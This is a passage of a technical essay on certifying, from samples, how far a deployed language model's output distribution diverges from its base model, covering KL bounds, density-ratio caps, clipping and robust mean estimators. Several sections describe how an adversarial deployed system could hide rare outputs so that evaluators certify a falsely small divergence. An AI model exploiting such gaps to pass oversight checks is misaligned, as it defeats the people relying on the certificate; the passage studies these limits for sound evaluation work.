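The simple version of the argument fails if the evaluator can also compute p(x) and q(x). Suppose P is identical to Q, so the ratio p/q is exactly 1 at every sample. Under P′, the ratio is 1 − γ = 0.99999 at every ordinary sample, and a careful evaluator could infer that the missing 0.00001 of probability is somewhere else.

A different alternative leaves no such trace. Choose a set B with P(B) = γ and leave P unchanged outside it. Inside B, move all of the probability γ onto a subset C that is extremely rare under Q, and spread it there in proportion to q. The density now matches P's at every point outside B, and

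KL(P′||Q) = (the contribution from outside B) + γ·ln(γ/Q(C)).

The contribution from outside C is at least −1/e, because negative values of L can lower the average by at most 1/e. The contribution from C grows without limit as Q(C) shrinks.

The evaluator can also query m points that never came up in sampling. Suppose we divide the outputs into 1/γ sets, each with probability γ under P, and pick one of them, B, at random. The n samples and m queries touch at most n + m of the sets, so they touch B with probability at most (n + m)γ. With 10,000 samples, a million queries and γ = 10⁻⁸, that is about 1%. At least one fixed choice of B is touched with probability no higher than this, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For continuous outputs, γ can be arbitrarily small, so no finite number of queries is enough to give an upper bound.

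With a language model, the evaluator can see the whole next-token distribution at each step of a sampled text. Suppose that the base and the deployed system both open one reply in 100,000 with the same unusual sentence. After that sentence, the deployed system always recites a fixed 1,000-token string to which the base assigns about 20 nats per token. The two systems are otherwise identical. The string adds 0.2 nats to the KL divergence. In about 90% of evaluations, none of 10,000 samples opens with the sentence, so the two next-token distributions agree at every step the evaluator sees. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is then exactly zero, with zero sample variance.

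The two probability functions determine the KL divergence, but nobody can compute it by summing over every possible text. To get an upper bound, an evaluator would have to prove something about the model's internals that holds for all texts.

### The ln N limit on lower bounds

Machine learning researchers more often cite a result about lower bounds. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that no distribution-free lower bound on KL(P||Q) can usefully exceed ln N when the evaluator knows P completely but has only N samples from Q.

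The proof also uses a mixture, but it modifies Q rather than P, replacing Q with Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P. Then p/q̃ is at most N everywhere, so KL(P||Q̃) ≤ ln N. A lower bound B that is valid with failure probability δ therefore exceeds ln N with probability at most δ when the samples come from Q̃. For N ≥ 2, all N samples from Q̃ come from its Q component with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≥ 1/4, and in that case they have the same distribution as N samples from Q. Therefore B exceeds ln N with probability at most 4δ when the samples come from Q.

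| | Upper bound on KL(P\|\|Q) | Lower bound on KL(P\|\|Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator knows | Q | P |
| Evaluator samples | P | Q |
| Change that samples miss | Adding a little of R to P | Adding a little of P to Q |
| Effect on KL | Raises it without limit | Lowers it to ln N or less |
| Consequence | Infinite with probability at least 1 − α | At most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ |
| With 10,000 samples | No finite value | 9.2 nats |

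The limit on lower bounds is less severe, because the largest KL that can be certified grows with N, though slowly. Certifying that the KL is at least 20 nats takes e²⁰, or about 485 million, samples. No number of samples yields a finite upper bound. This is also true if the evaluator knows P and samples Q, because an adversary can delete from Q a small set of outputs that P sometimes produces. The deletion makes the KL infinite and usually leaves the samples unchanged.

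The ln N limit also disappears in the setting that matters most here, where the evaluator samples P and computes L exactly. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that certain tests for the mean of a non-negative variable are valid at every sample size, with no limit on moments. Inverting such a test gives a lower confidence bound on the mean. L can be negative, but replacing every value below −10 with −10 raises its mean by at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005 nats, and adding 10 then makes it non-negative. Suppose all 10,000 samples have L = 1,000. One of these tests, based on a likelihood ratio, then gives a 95% lower bound on the KL of 1,010 × 0.05^(1/10,000) − 10, or about 999.7 nats.

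*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes the same asymmetry for other quantities. Data can support the statement that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a tiny extra peak may lie where no sample has fallen. Donoho's lower bound is the smallest value of the quantity among all distributions compatible with the data. Taking the largest value instead gives no useful upper bound on KL, because KL can be arbitrarily large among those distributions.

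### What a floor on the base probabilities changes

The proof needed outputs of arbitrarily small base probability. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so if the base gives each one a positive probability, those probabilities have a minimum above zero. Suppose that every next token has probability at least e^(−20), about two in a billion, and that outputs are 1,000 tokens long. Then q(x) ≥ e^(−20,000) for every output, and since p(x) ≤ 1, L is at most 20,000 nats. McAllester and Stratos note that such a lower bound on q exists for any language model that falls back on a uniform distribution over characters. But the evaluator has to know the bound already, because it cannot be determined from samples.

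The adversary can now add at most γ × 20,000 nats, so finite bounds exist. What remains is the probability that the samples could have missed, multiplied by the range. If an event has probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, then 10,000 samples miss it with probability (1 − 3 × 10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 5%. An evaluator who has seen nothing unusual in 10,000 samples can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the unseen outputs have total probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If L is 20,000 on all of them, they contribute

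3 × 10⁻⁴ × 20,000 = 6 nats.

Suppose the deployed system is identical to the base and an adversary adds the least likely text, with L near 20,000, at weight γ. The last column, calculated from the earlier inequality, gives the share of evaluations in which a valid 95% bound computed from the samples must be at least as large as the KL added.

| Weight γ | Chance that 10,000 samples miss it | KL added, in nats | Share of evaluations |
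|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 0.2 | 94% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 2.0 | 86% |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 6.0 | No constraint |

So a true KL of zero forces a reported bound of 4.6 nats or more at least half the time.

For any bounded quantity, a difference in means is hardest to detect when it comes from rare, enormous values. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, work out how well a test can separate a variable between 0 and 1 with a low mean from one with a higher mean. For a single observation, the hardest pair to separate takes only the values 0 and 1, and the best test's power exceeds its error rate by only the difference between the two means. When L is rescaled to that range, averages of 1 and 7 nats differ by 6/20,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same as the unseen probability above.

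Simple methods do much worse than 6 nats. The floor also bounds −ln q(x), and McAllester and Stratos give a standard interval for its average. The interval's half-width is the range of −ln q(x) times √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which is 272 nats for a range of 20,000, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05.

Even a KL bound of 6 nats is a weak certificate, because with a base harm rate of 10⁻⁹ it allows the deployed system to do harm in about 32% of runs. Cutting the gap to 0.1 nats would take about 600,000 samples. The gap also grows with output length, reaching 60 nats at the original sample size for an agent whose episodes run to 10,000 tokens.

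Raising the floor on the base model's token probabilities helps only up to a point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one next token always has probability 1/50,000 or less, which is a negative log probability of at least 10.8 nats. Under any base model, some 1,000-token text therefore has a negative log probability of at least about 10,800 nats, so 10,000 samples leave a gap of at least 3.2 nats.

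## Bounded density ratios and clipped measurements

A floor on the base model's token probabilities is one way to cap the ratio p(x)/q(x) at some number M. L is then at most ln M on every output, and samples can give a finite upper bound on KL. To get this bound from 100,000 samples with ln M = 1,000, the textbook inequality adds 4.8 nats to the sample average, while better methods add less than 0.1.

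### Averages of quantities with a known range

Let Z be a quantity that always lies in an interval of length R, and let Z̄ be its average over n independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that

E[Z] ≤ Z̄ + R·√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The proof rests on Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for every real s:

ln E[e^(s(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ s²R²/8.

At s = 0 the left side and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is the variance of Z under a reweighted distribution on the same interval of length R, so it is at most R²/4. Integrating twice gives the lemma. For s > 0, it then follows by Markov's inequality that Z̄ falls short of E[Z] by ε or more with probability at most e^(−snε + ns²R²/8). Choosing s = 4ε/R² makes this bound e^(−2nε²/R²), and setting that equal to α and solving for ε gives the margin.

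Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the values of Z are widely spread or nearly constant. Bennett's inequality uses the variance V, and its margin is √(2V·ln(1/α)/n) + R·ln(1/α)/(3n). The range now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, but evaluators do not know V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance V̂:

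E[Z] ≤ Z̄ + √(2V̂·ln(2/α)/n) + 7R·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

They first prove that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than R·√(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. Substituting this into Bennett's first term adds at most 2R·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1), which raises the coefficient of the last term from 1/3 to 7/3. Both this inequality and Bennett's can fail, so each is given a failure probability of δ = α/2. The sample variance can be zero when a rare string is missing from the sample, but the last term covers that case by allowing for unseen values as large as the range permits.

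A third method comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether the mean could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the samples will come in below m. Each sample multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λ·(m − Zᵢ),

where the gambler picks the stake λ before seeing Zᵢ and keeps it small enough that the factor is never negative. If the mean really is m, every factor averages 1 whatever the stakes, so the expected final capital is 1. By Markov's inequality it then reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The evaluator discards each m for which the capital reaches 1/α, and the largest m left is the upper bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set the stakes from the variance of earlier samples and suggest never exceeding half or three quarters of the largest permitted stake. In their simulations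 these intervals were much tighter than Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein ones when the data had low variance and a lopsided distribution. Values of L from a system close to its base would have both properties.

All three methods need a range that the evaluator knows before looking at the data. Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein bound also need independent samples, while betting needs only that each sample has the same mean given the ones before it. Tokens within a text do not satisfy either condition, so n has to count whole texts, and a hundred texts of 1,000 tokens give n = 100.

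### Long outputs widen the range

Hoeffding's inequality requires a lower bound on L as well as the upper bound ln M. The evaluator can raise every value below −10 to −10, which never lowers the mean and adds at most e^(−10) nats to it. The values then lie in a range of width ln M + 10.

For text, ln M grows with length. The table takes a cap of 1 nat per token and 99% confidence.

| Tokens per output | Range of L in nats | Hoeffding margin with 100,000 samples | Samples for a margin of 0.1 |
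|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.096 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 110 | 0.53 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 4.8 | 235 million |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 48 | 23 billion |

The margin grows in proportion to length, so the number of samples needed to keep it fixed grows with the square of the length. At 1,000 tokens, the margin alone makes the certificate useless. Even if L averaged zero over the sample, the upper bound on KL would be 4.8 nats, which at a base harm rate of 10⁻⁹ would allow the deployed system to do harm in up to 26% of runs.

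Sampling from the base Q gives a much weaker guarantee. Kulynych and Asoodeh analyze an algorithm that draws from Q and weights each sample by p/q, and they prove an error bound of order M/√n, with M in place of ln M. For ln M = 10 and 100,000 samples, M/√n is about 70, while the probability being estimated is at most 1.

### Does a known cap make the samples pointless?

An evaluator who knows M already has KL ≤ ln M and P(A) ≤ M·Q(A) without drawing anything. It can therefore seem circular to assume a cap in order to certify closeness. For some systems the objection is right. For a quantilizer restricted to the top fraction f of the base, L equals ln(1/f) on every output, so the KL is exactly ln M. Best-of-N sampling comes close. If no two outputs tie on reward, the ratio is N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of base outputs with a lower reward. Under P, ln u averages −1/N, which gives

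KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL is less than one nat below ln N however large N becomes.

| System | ln M | True KL | Most that samples could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 tokens, at most 1 nat each, mostly unchanged | 1,000 | 0.2 | 999.8 |

A small cap M on the density ratio limits harm better than an exact KL. If Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, even a certified KL of 0.1 nats bounds P(A) no more tightly than a cap of M = 6.8 million (ln M = 15.7). Once ln M passes 20.7, M·Q(A) exceeds 1 and the cap by itself offers no protection. Samples matter when the cap is this large and typical outputs have density ratios far below it.

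There is also a way to get far below ln M without samples, if the evaluator knows that every token's log ratio is small in both directions. For a single next token, let Z be minus its log ratio. The average of e^Z under P is the average of q/p, which is 1 when both models can produce the same tokens, so ln E[e^(Z − E[Z])] is exactly the KL of that step. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) applies Hoeffding's lemma to this identity and obtains

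KL of one step ≤ (range of the token's log ratio)²/8.

The log ratio for each token has a finite range because the vocabulary and the models' scores are finite. If every log ratio stays within ±0.05 in every context, ln M for 1,000 tokens is 50 nats, but each token adds at most 0.1²/8 = 0.00125 nats to the divergence, and the whole output at most 1.25. With ±1 nat per token, the same formula gives a bound of 500 nats, half of ln M, so the evaluator needs samples again.

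*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a similar bound for a model steered by adding a vector u during generation. If the matrix W converts u into changes in the token scores, the KL divergence at each step is at most ½‖Wu‖². Hoeffding's lemma halves this to ¼‖Wu‖², since the largest and smallest entries of Wu differ by at most √2‖Wu‖. Neither bound depends on which outputs are sampled, but the limit on the score changes has to hold in every context the model could reach, including those that never appear in the samples.

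Fine-tuned language models are the obvious candidates for a true KL far below ln M. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2, at every token of the tuned models' responses to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other, whose training had no KL penalty. Where the two distributions differed, the tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at a much larger share of positions.

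Small per-token changes can still add up over a long response. The team's token counts imply responses of very roughly 3,600 tokens for the second version. An average KL of 0.1 nats at 17% of those positions would total about 60 nats, and no sampling method can certify an upper bound below the true divergence. The measurements also come from outputs that the tuned models wrote, so they describe the bulk of L and leave M unknown.

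### Clipping the measurement

Hoeffding's margin is large because the inequality allows for any share of the samples to be as high as 1,000 nats. One apparent fix is to clip the measurement, replacing every observed L above a threshold c with c and leaving the model unchanged. With c = 20, the range falls from 1,010 nats to 30.

The resulting bound applies to E[min(L, c)], which is never larger than KL and can be much smaller. The system that copies Llama 2-chat in 99% of runs and otherwise emits a string with L near 1,335 has a KL of 13.3 nats. In 100,000 samples the string appears about 1,000 times, but after clipping at 20 the average is only 0.01 × 20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Adding a Hoeffding margin of 0.15 gives a certificate of 0.34 nats, which is too low by a factor of 39. More samples shrink the margin and so move the certificate slightly further below the KL.

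Raising low values of L increases its mean, so an upper bound on the clipped mean is still valid for the original mean, though slightly looser. Lowering high values to c reduces the mean by E[(L − c)⁺], the average amount by which L exceeds c (counted as zero when it does not). The clipped data can't bound this amount, so an upper bound on the clipped mean may be too low for the original mean.

When the ratio itself is clipped, the evaluator can estimate how much clipping lowers the average. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) studies ratios used as weights on samples from the distribution in the denominator, here Q. Under Q, the ratio p/q averages exactly 1 as long as Q can produce everything P can. Clipping it at B therefore lowers the average by exactly 1 − E_Q[min(p/q, B)], which the evaluator can estimate from the clipped values alone.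 The same approach doesn't work for L, because the average of L is the unknown that the evaluator is trying to bound.

Whether clipping matters also depends on which system the samples come from. Kulynych and Asoodeh compared versions of a Llama model on outputs of up to 512 tokens and clipped each output's log ratio to [−50, 50] to keep the exponentials within the computer's numerical range. They drew the outputs from Q, where a log ratio above 50 has probability at most e^(−50), so the upper limit would almost never apply. With samples from P, the same limit could lower the KL estimate by any amount.

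### Adding the tail back

With a cap, the missing amount is easy to bound. Any L is the sum of min(L, c) and its excess over c. The excess is zero unless L > c, and then it is at most ln M − c. Taking averages under P,

KL(P||Q) ≤ E[min(L, c)] + P(L > c)·(ln M − c).

An evaluator can bound both terms on the right from samples. The first is the average of a quantity that has a short range once it is also clipped from below. The second needs only an upper bound on the exceedance probability P(L > c), which requires no assumption about tails and is useful on its own. If k of the n samples exceed c, the upper limit on P(L > c) is the largest p for which k or fewer exceedances occur with probability at least α′. For k = 0, p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α′, so it is close to ln(1/α′)/n.

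Suppose n = 100,000, ln M = 1,000, the log ratios are clipped to [−10, 20], and no sample exceeds 20. If each of the two statements has a failure probability of at most 0.005, both hold with probability at least 0.99.

- The clipped mean has range 30, and its Hoeffding margin is 30 × √(ln 200/200,000) = 0.154 nats.
- The exceedance probability is at most ln 200/100,000 = 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying by 1,000 − 20 gives 0.052 nats.

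The total margin is 0.21 nats, compared with 4.8 from Hoeffding's inequality on the full range. It is smaller because the cap applies only to the small probability that the samples could have missed, which shrinks as 1/n, while the 1/√n margin now depends on the short range.

The variance-sensitive methods use the same fact and do even better. Suppose the 100,000 values all lie between −10 and 20, with a mean of 0.20 nats and a variance of 0.40, the variance L would have if it were Gaussian with that mean.

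| Method | Margin in nats | Certified KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, full range | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Clipped mean plus tail, with Hoeffding | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Empirical Bernstein, full range | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Clipped mean plus tail, with empirical Bernstein | 0.063 | 0.26 |
| Betting, full range, stakes at three quarters of the maximum | 0.062 | 0.26 |

Little further improvement is possible. Even if the deployed system were identical to the base, an adversary could add an output with L near 1,000 at a weight of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, so any valid 99% bound would have to be at least 0.039 nats in half of all evaluations.

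Betting on the full range matches the best clipped version and doesn't require choosing a threshold. The clipped version is easier to check because M appears in only one term. A reader who trusts only ln M = 10,000 can replace 980 with 9,980, which raises the clipped Hoeffding margin from 0.21 to 0.68. The full-range Hoeffding margin would rise to 48.

The evaluator has to fix c before seeing the samples or choose it from a separate batch, because setting it just above the largest value observed in the same data would invalidate the confidence statement. A lower threshold gives a smaller margin as long as L rarely exceeds it. With c = 10 and no exceedances, the margin would be 0.155 instead of 0.21.

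A cap can also convert a different distance into KL. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, generalise a bound by Birgé and Massart, which in the notation used here is

KL(P||Q) ≤ (2 + ln M)·H, with H = 2·(1 − E_P[√(q/p)]).

H is a form of the squared Hellinger distance. A very large L brings √(q/p) close to zero, so unseen outputs of weight γ can lower the average of √(q/p) by little more than γ. Samples can therefore bound H without a cap on L. The resulting bound on the divergence can be loose because the factor in front of H multiplies the whole distance, not just the part from unseen outputs. For a Gaussian L with mean 0.2, H is 0.098, and with ln M = 1,000 the bound is 98 nats.

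### Exceedances and wrong caps

For each sample that exceeds the threshold, the tail term allows for a value as large as ln M. The table continues the Hoeffding version of the example.

| Samples above 20, out of 100,000 | Upper limit on P(L > 20) | Tail term in nats | Total margin in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0053% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.0074% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.021% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
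| 100 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.08% | 10.6 | 10.8 |

The bound stays valid in every row. For the system that emits the improbable string in 1% of runs, and a cap of ln M = 1,340, it comes to about 14.7 nats against a true KL of 13.3. It is loose when the exceedances are mild. If ten samples had L between 20 and 30, the formula would still price them at up to 1,000. A second threshold fixes much of this. For c₁ < c₂,

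KL ≤ E[min(L, c₁)] + P(L > c₁)·(c₂ − c₁) + P(L > c₂)·(ln M − c₂).

If the thresholds are 20 and 100, and ten samples exceed the first but none exceed the second, the margin is 0.23 nats instead of 0.36. This accounts for splitting the 1% failure probability three ways.

A cap that is too low is a more serious fault, because evaluators can seldom detect it from samples. Suppose the evaluator uses ln M = 1,000, and the deployed system copies the base except that, at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, it emits a string with L = 10,000. Its KL is 0.25 nats. In 8% of evaluations the string never appears and the evaluator certifies a false bound of 0.21, although the stated failure rate was 1%. With L at 1,000,000 and a rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL is 1 nat and about 90% of evaluations produce a false certificate. If any observed L exceeds ln M, the cap is wrong and the evaluator should discard the certificate. Seeing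 no such value is weak evidence that the cap holds.

The cap M therefore has to come from a proof about the two models or from a design that enforces it, not from the largest observed L. It also has to hold for the systems that actually run. A proof about the full next-token distributions does not cover a base model that samples only from its most likely tokens. Changes of software matter too, and a cap proved for the original weights has to be proved again for a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. Kulynych and Asoodeh compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same model on a different serving engine and with two quantized versions. They estimated limits on how much the rate of compliance with harmful requests could change, and these were fairly narrow for the change of engine and loose for the quantized models.

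### Assuming a share instead of a cap

Without a cap, a clipped mean can still control KL if the evaluator assumes that large values contribute only a limited share of it. Grünwald and Mehta call this the witness condition. In terms of L, it requires constants u and s, with s between 0 and 1, such that

E[L·1{L ≤ u}] ≥ s·KL(P||Q),

where 1{L ≤ u} is 1 if L is at most u and 0 otherwise. Since min(L, u) is never smaller than L·1{L ≤ u}, it follows that KL ≤ E[min(L, u)]/s. With u = 20 and s = ½, an evaluator could double the bound on the clipped mean and have a bound on KL. A ratio cap is the special case u = ln M and s = 1, and Grünwald and Mehta show that the condition can also hold for some heavy-tailed quantities.

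They motivate the condition with a predictor that it excludes. This predictor has loss 0 with probability 1 − 1/j and loss 2j otherwise, so its average loss is 2, while a reference predictor always has loss 1. If j = 1,000,000, an evaluator with 100,000 samples has about a 90% chance of seeing only zeros for this predictor. It then looks one unit better than the reference, although its average loss is one unit worse.

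If u is 20, the system with the improbable string violates the witness condition for every positive s, because the values of L below 20 average out slightly negative while the KL is 13.3 nats. An evaluator whose sample missed the string would see no sign of the violation. So the evaluator must know from outside the sample that the witness condition holds, as with the cap. The witness condition is also harder to establish, because a cap can follow from the arithmetic of the two models' scores, whereas the share of KL from values of L above u depends on how often the deployed system produces its most extreme outputs.

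## Assuming a limit on moments or tails

A ratio cap rules out every output with L above ln M, while a limit on the variance of L only forces large values to be rare. Suppose the evaluator knows that the standard deviation of L is at most σ. If outputs with total weight γ have L near some large value ℓ, they add about γℓ to the KL and about γℓ² to the variance. Since γℓ² can be at most about σ², γℓ can be at most about σ√γ. With σ = 4 nats, slightly above the 3.6 estimated earlier for the tuned GPT-2, outputs that together appear once in 100,000 runs can add at most about 0.013 nats, whereas without a limit they could add any amount.

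### Three estimates that use a known variance

The plain average of n sampled log ratios has variance at most σ²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average is therefore within σ/√(αn) of the KL with probability at least 1 − α. This margin grows as 1/√α, so at α = 10⁻⁶ it is 1,000σ/√n.

Other estimators have errors that grow only with √ln(1/α), and Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey them. The simplest is the median of means:

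1. Split the samples into k = 8·ln(1/α) equal blocks, rounding k up.
2. Average L within each block.
3. Report the median of the block averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the KL with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than this only if at least half the block averages do, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most e^(−k/8) ≤ α. So with probability at least 1 − α, the error is at most σ√(32·ln(1/α)/n).

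Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, started from the fact that the plain average is the number θ at which the differences Lᵢ − θ sum to zero. His estimator solves a modified equation,

Σ ψ(λ(Lᵢ − θ)) = 0, with ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

ψ(x) is almost x near zero but grows only logarithmically for large x. The scale λ is about √(2·ln(1/α)/n)/σ. For σ = 4, n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, a sample 100 nats above θ counts as 99 nats above it, and one 10,000 nats above counts as about 2,400.

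The proof that the solution is rarely too low uses the inequality e^(−ψ(x)) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for every x. At θ = KL − d it gives

E[e^(−ψ(λ(L − θ)))] ≤ 1 − λd + λ²(σ² + d²)/2.

The right side is finite even when L has no exponential moments. By Markov's inequality over n samples, the sum of the ψ terms at θ is at least n(λd − λ²(σ² + d²)/2) − ln(1/α) with probability at least 1 − α. When this is positive, the solution lies above KL − d. The best λ gives

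d = σ√(2·ln(1/α)/(n − 2·ln(1/α))).

The table compares the margins in nats for σ = 4 and n = 100,000.

| Method | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 10⁻⁴ | α = 10⁻⁶ | σ needed to compute the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average with Chebyshev | 0.057 | 0.126 | 1.26 | 12.6 | No |
| Median of means | 0.124 | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.266 | No |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.066 | Yes |

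At ordinary confidence levels, the median of means has a worse guarantee than the plain average. Its guarantee is better only when α is very small. An evaluator needs such a small α when certifying many systems at once.

### The plain average errs upwards

Lugosi and Mendelson note that Chebyshev's margin is essentially the best possible for the plain average if only the variance is known. An output with L = 12,649 and probability 10⁻⁷ comes close to that worst case. It contributes 16 to the variance, which is all of σ², but only 0.001 nats to the KL. It appears among the 100,000 samples in 1% of evaluations, and then it raises the average by 0.126 nats.

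That error is harmless to a certificate, because it makes the estimate too high. For the average to be too low by as much, L would need rare, hugely negative values, and the bound P(L ≤ −t) ≤ e^(−t) excludes them. The plain average therefore has a much better guarantee on the side that matters. Let V be a known limit on E[L²], which equals σ² + KL². For 0 < s ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0, e^(−sx) ≤ 1 − sx + s²x²/2. For negative x the left side can exceed the right, but by at most s³e^(−x). Since E[e^(−L)] ≤ 1,

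E[e^(−sL)] ≤ 1 − s·KL + s²V/2 + s³.

Markov's inequality with s = √(2·ln(1/α)/(nV)), provided this is at most 1, then gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

KL ≤ (sample average of L) + √(2V·ln(1/α)/n) + 2·ln(1/α)/(nV).

With V = 16, n = 100,000 and α = 0.01, the margin is 0.038 nats, the same as for Catoni's estimator. If the limit on σ is right, the more elaborate estimators help the developer avoid needlessly high bounds, but they don't reduce the chance of a false certificate.

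### Little room is left in the constants

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, reach the constant √2 without using σ. They take a median-of-means guess, then replace a fraction of each sample with that guess. The fraction is proportional to the sample's squared distance from the guess, capped at 1. The fractions sum to ⅓·ln(1/α), so at 99% confidence they replace the equivalent of 1.5 samples out of 100,000. The error is σ√(2·ln(1/α)/n) times a factor that approaches 1 as α and ln(1/α)/n both go to zero. The theorem does not give the factor's size at a given n, so it does not by itself yield a certificate.

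For a known σ, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, find the exact limit. They search over all estimators of Catoni's general form, with any non-decreasing function in place of ψ. The best one errs by more than Δ in a given direction with probability at most

e^(−nr), where r = ½·ln(1 + Δ²/σ²),

and no estimator of any kind achieves a faster exponential rate. For Δ = 0.1, σ = 4 and α = 0.01 this requires 14,742 samples, and Catoni's formula requires 14,746. A better estimator would save almost nothing here, whereas halving σ would cut the sample size by a factor of four.

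### When the variance is infinite

In the earlier example with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a Gaussian base, L has infinite variance but finite moments of every order below 1.5. Suppose the evaluator knows a limit m on E|L − KL|^r for some order r between 1 and 2. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, prove that no estimator can then guarantee an error of smaller order than

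m^(1/r) · (ln(1/α)/n)^((r−1)/r).

The median of means achieves this order. *A Generalized Catoni's M-estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) also achieves it, with an estimator that replaces x²/2 in ψ with |x|^r/r. A different multiple of |x|^r gives a better constant, which van Parys and Zwart prove is the best possible when α is small.

For r = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, the same slow rate that the plain average had in that example. Setting m = 8 corresponds to a typical spread of 4 nats, which is comparable to σ = 4. With 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, the optimised estimator then has a margin of roughly 0.16 nats instead of 0.038. Reducing the margin to 0.038 would take about 7 million samples.

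### Finite is not the same as known

The median of means and the estimator of Lee and Valiant don't need σ as an input, and their error bounds hold for any L with finite variance. But those bounds depend on σ, so an evaluator who has no value for σ gets an estimate without a high-confidence bound. Catoni likewise notes that if we know only that the variance is finite, an estimator can adapt to it, but no confidence interval can be computed from the data. Wang and Ramdas add that the lower limit on the width of any valid interval goes to infinity with σ.

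For text, σ is almost automatically finite. With the earlier floor of e^(−20) on token probabilities, it is at most about 10,000 for a 1,000-token output. For that σ and 100,000 samples, Catoni's margin is 96 nats.

The sample standard deviation can't replace an assumed limit on the variance, because rare outputs affect the variance even more than the mean. An output with L = 10,000 and probability 10⁻⁶ adds 0.01 nats to the KL but 100 to the variance.

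Catoni shows that the variance can be estimated if the kurtosis, E[(L − KL)⁴]/σ⁴, is bounded. With 100,000 samples and a kurtosis of at most 10, his variance estimate is accurate to about 3%, and his simplified condition allows a kurtosis up to about 500. If outputs with weight γ dominate the variance, the kurtosis is about 1/γ, so limiting the kurtosis to 500 means assuming that these outputs appear about 200 times or more among the 100,000 samples. This assumption excludes the rare failures that make L hard to measure.

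Underestimating σ harms the robust estimators more than the plain average. Suppose an evaluator assumes σ ≤ 4, but the deployed system matches the base except that once in 10,000 runs it emits a string with L = 10,000. The KL is then 1 nat and the true σ is 100. The string appears about ten times in 100,000 samples.

| Method | Typical estimate | Certificate at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 1.04 |
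| Catoni's estimator | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Median of means | 0 | 0.15 |

The median of means splits the data into 37 blocks of about 2,700 samples, and only a quarter of the blocks contain the string, so the median comes from a block without it. Both robust methods give little weight to the outputs that make the system dangerous. An evaluator who inspects the raw values would see ten samples near 10,000 and drop the assumption, but someone who receives only the final number would not.

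### Rényi divergence

Differential privacy researchers often limit the exponential moments of L instead of its variance. The Rényi divergence of order a > 1, in the form given in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), is

D_a(P||Q) = ln E_P[(p/q)^(a−1)] / (a − 1) = ln E_P[e^((a−1)L)] / (a − 1).

For the three-reply chatbot, D₂ is 0.318 nats, between the KL of 0.167 and ln M = 1.61. This ordering holds in general. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) states that D_a never decreases as a rises and that it approaches KL as a approaches 1. An upper bound on D_a for any a > 1 is therefore also an upper bound on KL, with no samples needed. KL ≤ D_a follows from Jensen's inequality, since the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent.

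A finite D_a also gives L an exponential upper tail. Markov's inequality applied to e^((a−1)L) yields

P(L ≥ t) ≤ e^(−(a−1)(t − D_a)).

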